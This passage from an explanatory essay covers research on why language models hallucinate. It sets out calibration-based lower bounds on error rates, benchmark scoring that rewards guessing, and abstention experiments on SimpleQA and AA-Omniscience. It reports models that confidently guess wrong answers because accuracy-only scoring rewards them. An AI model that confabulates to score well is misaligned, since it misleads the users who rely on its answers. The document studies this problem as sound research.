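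Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For birthdays, the bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the set. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

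With 100 million examples, an *s* of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% in this case, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be. With a million examples, the last correction is much larger, and the lower bound drops below 8%.

These rates apply if people ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text. A user who asked about everyone equally often would probably see more errors, because famous people take up much of that text.

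Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a model from guessing. Suppose documents give an obscure person's birthday half the time and otherwise say it is unknown. A model that matches these documents will give a date half the time for an obscure person it has never encountered, and 364 out of 365 of those dates will be wrong.

### From judging statements to generating them

The bound is a special case of a more general result, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove by turning a language model into a judge. The judge accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. They test this judge on an equal mixture of true statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen false ones. If *V* is the number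 of valid statements, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − *V*/*E* − δ

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misjudging a statement:

- **Accepting a false statement.** The model gives this statement a probability above 1/*E*, so it generates the statement at least that often. The statement makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.
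- **Rejecting a true statement.** Because the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold make up about as much of its output as of real text. The valid ones can account for at most *V*/*E* of that output, so the rest must be false.

If a birthday is not in the model's training data, the model's best option is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. Right dates make up half the test, so the judge is wrong half the time. The model's error rate is therefore at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as for dates chosen at random.

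Both results depend on calibration, which ordinary pretraining encourages. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor, then rescaling the distribution so that it sums to one. They show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes as this factor moves away from one. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, so training should remove the miscalibration in any model flexible enough to make it.

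### How far the pretraining argument goes

Kalai and Vempala make the restrictive assumption that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others, which fails if facts follow patterns. For example, a model could learn to predict the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day. Their original bound also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays this correction is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless unless nearly every fact appears only once. The later version reduces the correction to 2/364.

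*Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework does not define truth independently of the documents. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and Vempala write that they could define facts separately without changing their results.

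Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They looked for exact coefficients linking false statements to miscalibration and to facts seen only once in training, but the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets to be useful. They therefore rely on the general pattern, which Kalai and colleagues consider largely consistent with the theory. The bound is not a formula for the error rate of a deployed model.

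The argument also gives no reason for errors about facts that appear many times. This fits country capitals, which models rarely get wrong, but it fits references to books and papers less well. Language models are notorious for inventing titles, even though real ones usually appear on personal web pages, in publication lists and in other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity might be responsible. The 2026 paper suggests poor representation, and notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of the same titles. The once-seen bound therefore probably explains very little about errors on the question about Karpathy's papers.

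### Scoring a guess

A pretrained model's tendency to guess need not persist after further training. Kalai and colleagues dispute the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, noting that developers could build a system that never hallucinates. It would use a database of answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system need not be calibrated in their sense, because it doesn't have to reproduce the distribution of its training text.

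They think guessing persists largely because of how developers score models. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining a score of 0. Even a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. If an error costs three points, the expected score for guessing becomes

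0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and the model should abstain. In general, with a penalty of *L* points, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to guess | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | At 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
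| 9 | Above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates answers to real users' requests out of 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might earn 5 or 6.

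The survey is good evidence about which scores developers publish, but more indirect evidence about why models confabulate, because many of these benchmarks test mathematics, programming or following instructions instead of recall from memory. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly based on these scores. That is plausible, but they don't measure how much confabulation results from those choices.

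### The same model with and without guessing

On the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often a model gives wrong answers. The researchers also tested both models with an added instruction saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure.

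| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a similar contrast from an earlier evaluation. A version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before answering abstained on 52% of the questions, while o4-mini abstained on 1%.

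The two results for GPT-5-mini are more useful here because the weights are the same in both. When told to guess, the model answered an extra 62% of the questions, but only about 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The model was therefore fairly good at identifying its poor candidate answers, and withholding them avoided nearly three quarters of the errors. Most of the wrong candidates, whatever produced them, became confabulations only when the model was told to guess.

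Scoring by accuracy can also discourage developers from adopting a method that works. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. The table shows how this check affected accuracy and a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Net score without check | Net score with check |
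|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have rejected it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests, which already penalise errors, are not enough, because they rarely make it onto the main leaderboards and a model that admits uncertainty still scores lower on the other benchmarks. They propose that questions in the main benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is a high one, so developers would not have to choose one level of caution for every test.

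Users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model's performance when a penalty is stated may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out partial expressions of doubt, such as a guess labelled as one. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail, and guessing then still scores better than abstaining.

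### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 are the standard evidence that post-training changes calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, in which a model has to give up some calibration to hallucinate less. However, their theory is about the probabilities of whole statements in generated text, and the plots only show the probabilities of the options A to D.

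The theory allows a model to stop confabulating without losing its sense of what it knows, because "calibration" can refer to either the model's confidence or the text it generates. A model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 has an accurate estimate of its own ignorance. If it picks a date at random from those probabilities, it will almost certainly be wrong, but it could instead use them to decide to abstain. It would then produce dates less often than its training text does, which would make it miscalibrated as a generator of text even though its confidence in each date is correct.

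Good calibration isn't enough to prevent confabulation, because the model's confidence also has to affect whether it answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong, report 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error.

In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise that it doesn't know the answer.

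### Training models to abstain

If rewards encourage guessing, changing the rewards should reduce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning by adding a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without severely lowering overall performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between accuracy and errors, as expected if rewards encourage guessing.

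*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question instead of keeping it fixed. It estimates the model's confidence from the repeated attempts at each question that its training method already requires. Accuracy stayed the same, and the method scored higher than a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets in an abstention benchmark, so the extra complexity seems to bring a fairly modest gain.

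Other results fit the incentive account less well. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), recent studies have found that models trained to abstain tend to answer a similar share of questions even when their training incentives differ. The training process itself may push the answer rates together. The paper proposes training a model only to answer well and using a separate estimate of its confidence to decide when it should abstain. Developers could then change how often the model abstains without retraining it.

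These findings may be compatible, because rewarding abstention can greatly reduce errors even if it is a poor way to set an exact level of caution.

### How often current models are confidently wrong

AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstention. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The table shows the models with the highest accuracy at three later dates. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the net score.

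| Date and question set | Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of responses that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, original | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| September 2026, original | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| December 2026, revised | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The April and September results use the original questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The latest improvement is therefore larger than it looks. Confident errors have become much rarer, mostly because the models know more. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains or answers partially.

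Some models do much better on that last measure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have rates of about 4%. However, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, has the next-lowest rate at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. A low rate is impressive only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Developers evidently have some choice about how readily a model answers, and the best choice depends on how harmful an error is.

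### What is left for interference to explain

The pretraining bound depends only on the probabilities a model gives to statements, so, like the bound on storage, it is the same however the model arranges its features. Confabulation therefore does not require interference. A network with a perpendicular direction for every feature would still invent birthdays if its training data lacked the real ones and it had learned to match text that usually gives a date.

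But a lower bound leaves room for other errors, and the general theorem suggests how interference would add to them. Anything that makes a model worse at separating true statements from false ones raises the theorem's minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model treats them identically and must be wrong at least half the time. A model would have the same problem with two people if their representations overlapped so completely that a later layer couldn't distinguish them, even if the training text described each person thousands of times.

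Facts that appear often in training are therefore the best place to look for interference, because the once-seen bound predicts no errors there. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored most of the facts they failed to recall, so a lack of training examples can't be the main reason for those failures, though a poor cue or a learned association still could be.

Incentives don't fully explain why models fail to abstain, either. Kalai and colleagues also told the four leading models in advance what abstaining was worth. With the equivalent of a three-point or nine-point penalty for errors, the models abstained more, but without the consistency check all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. A model that knew how likely it was to be right, and acted on that knowledge, would not have scored below zero on average. Years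 of scoring by accuracy may have taught the models to be overconfident. The models may also have mistaken familiar names for known answers, and overlapping features could be one reason for that.
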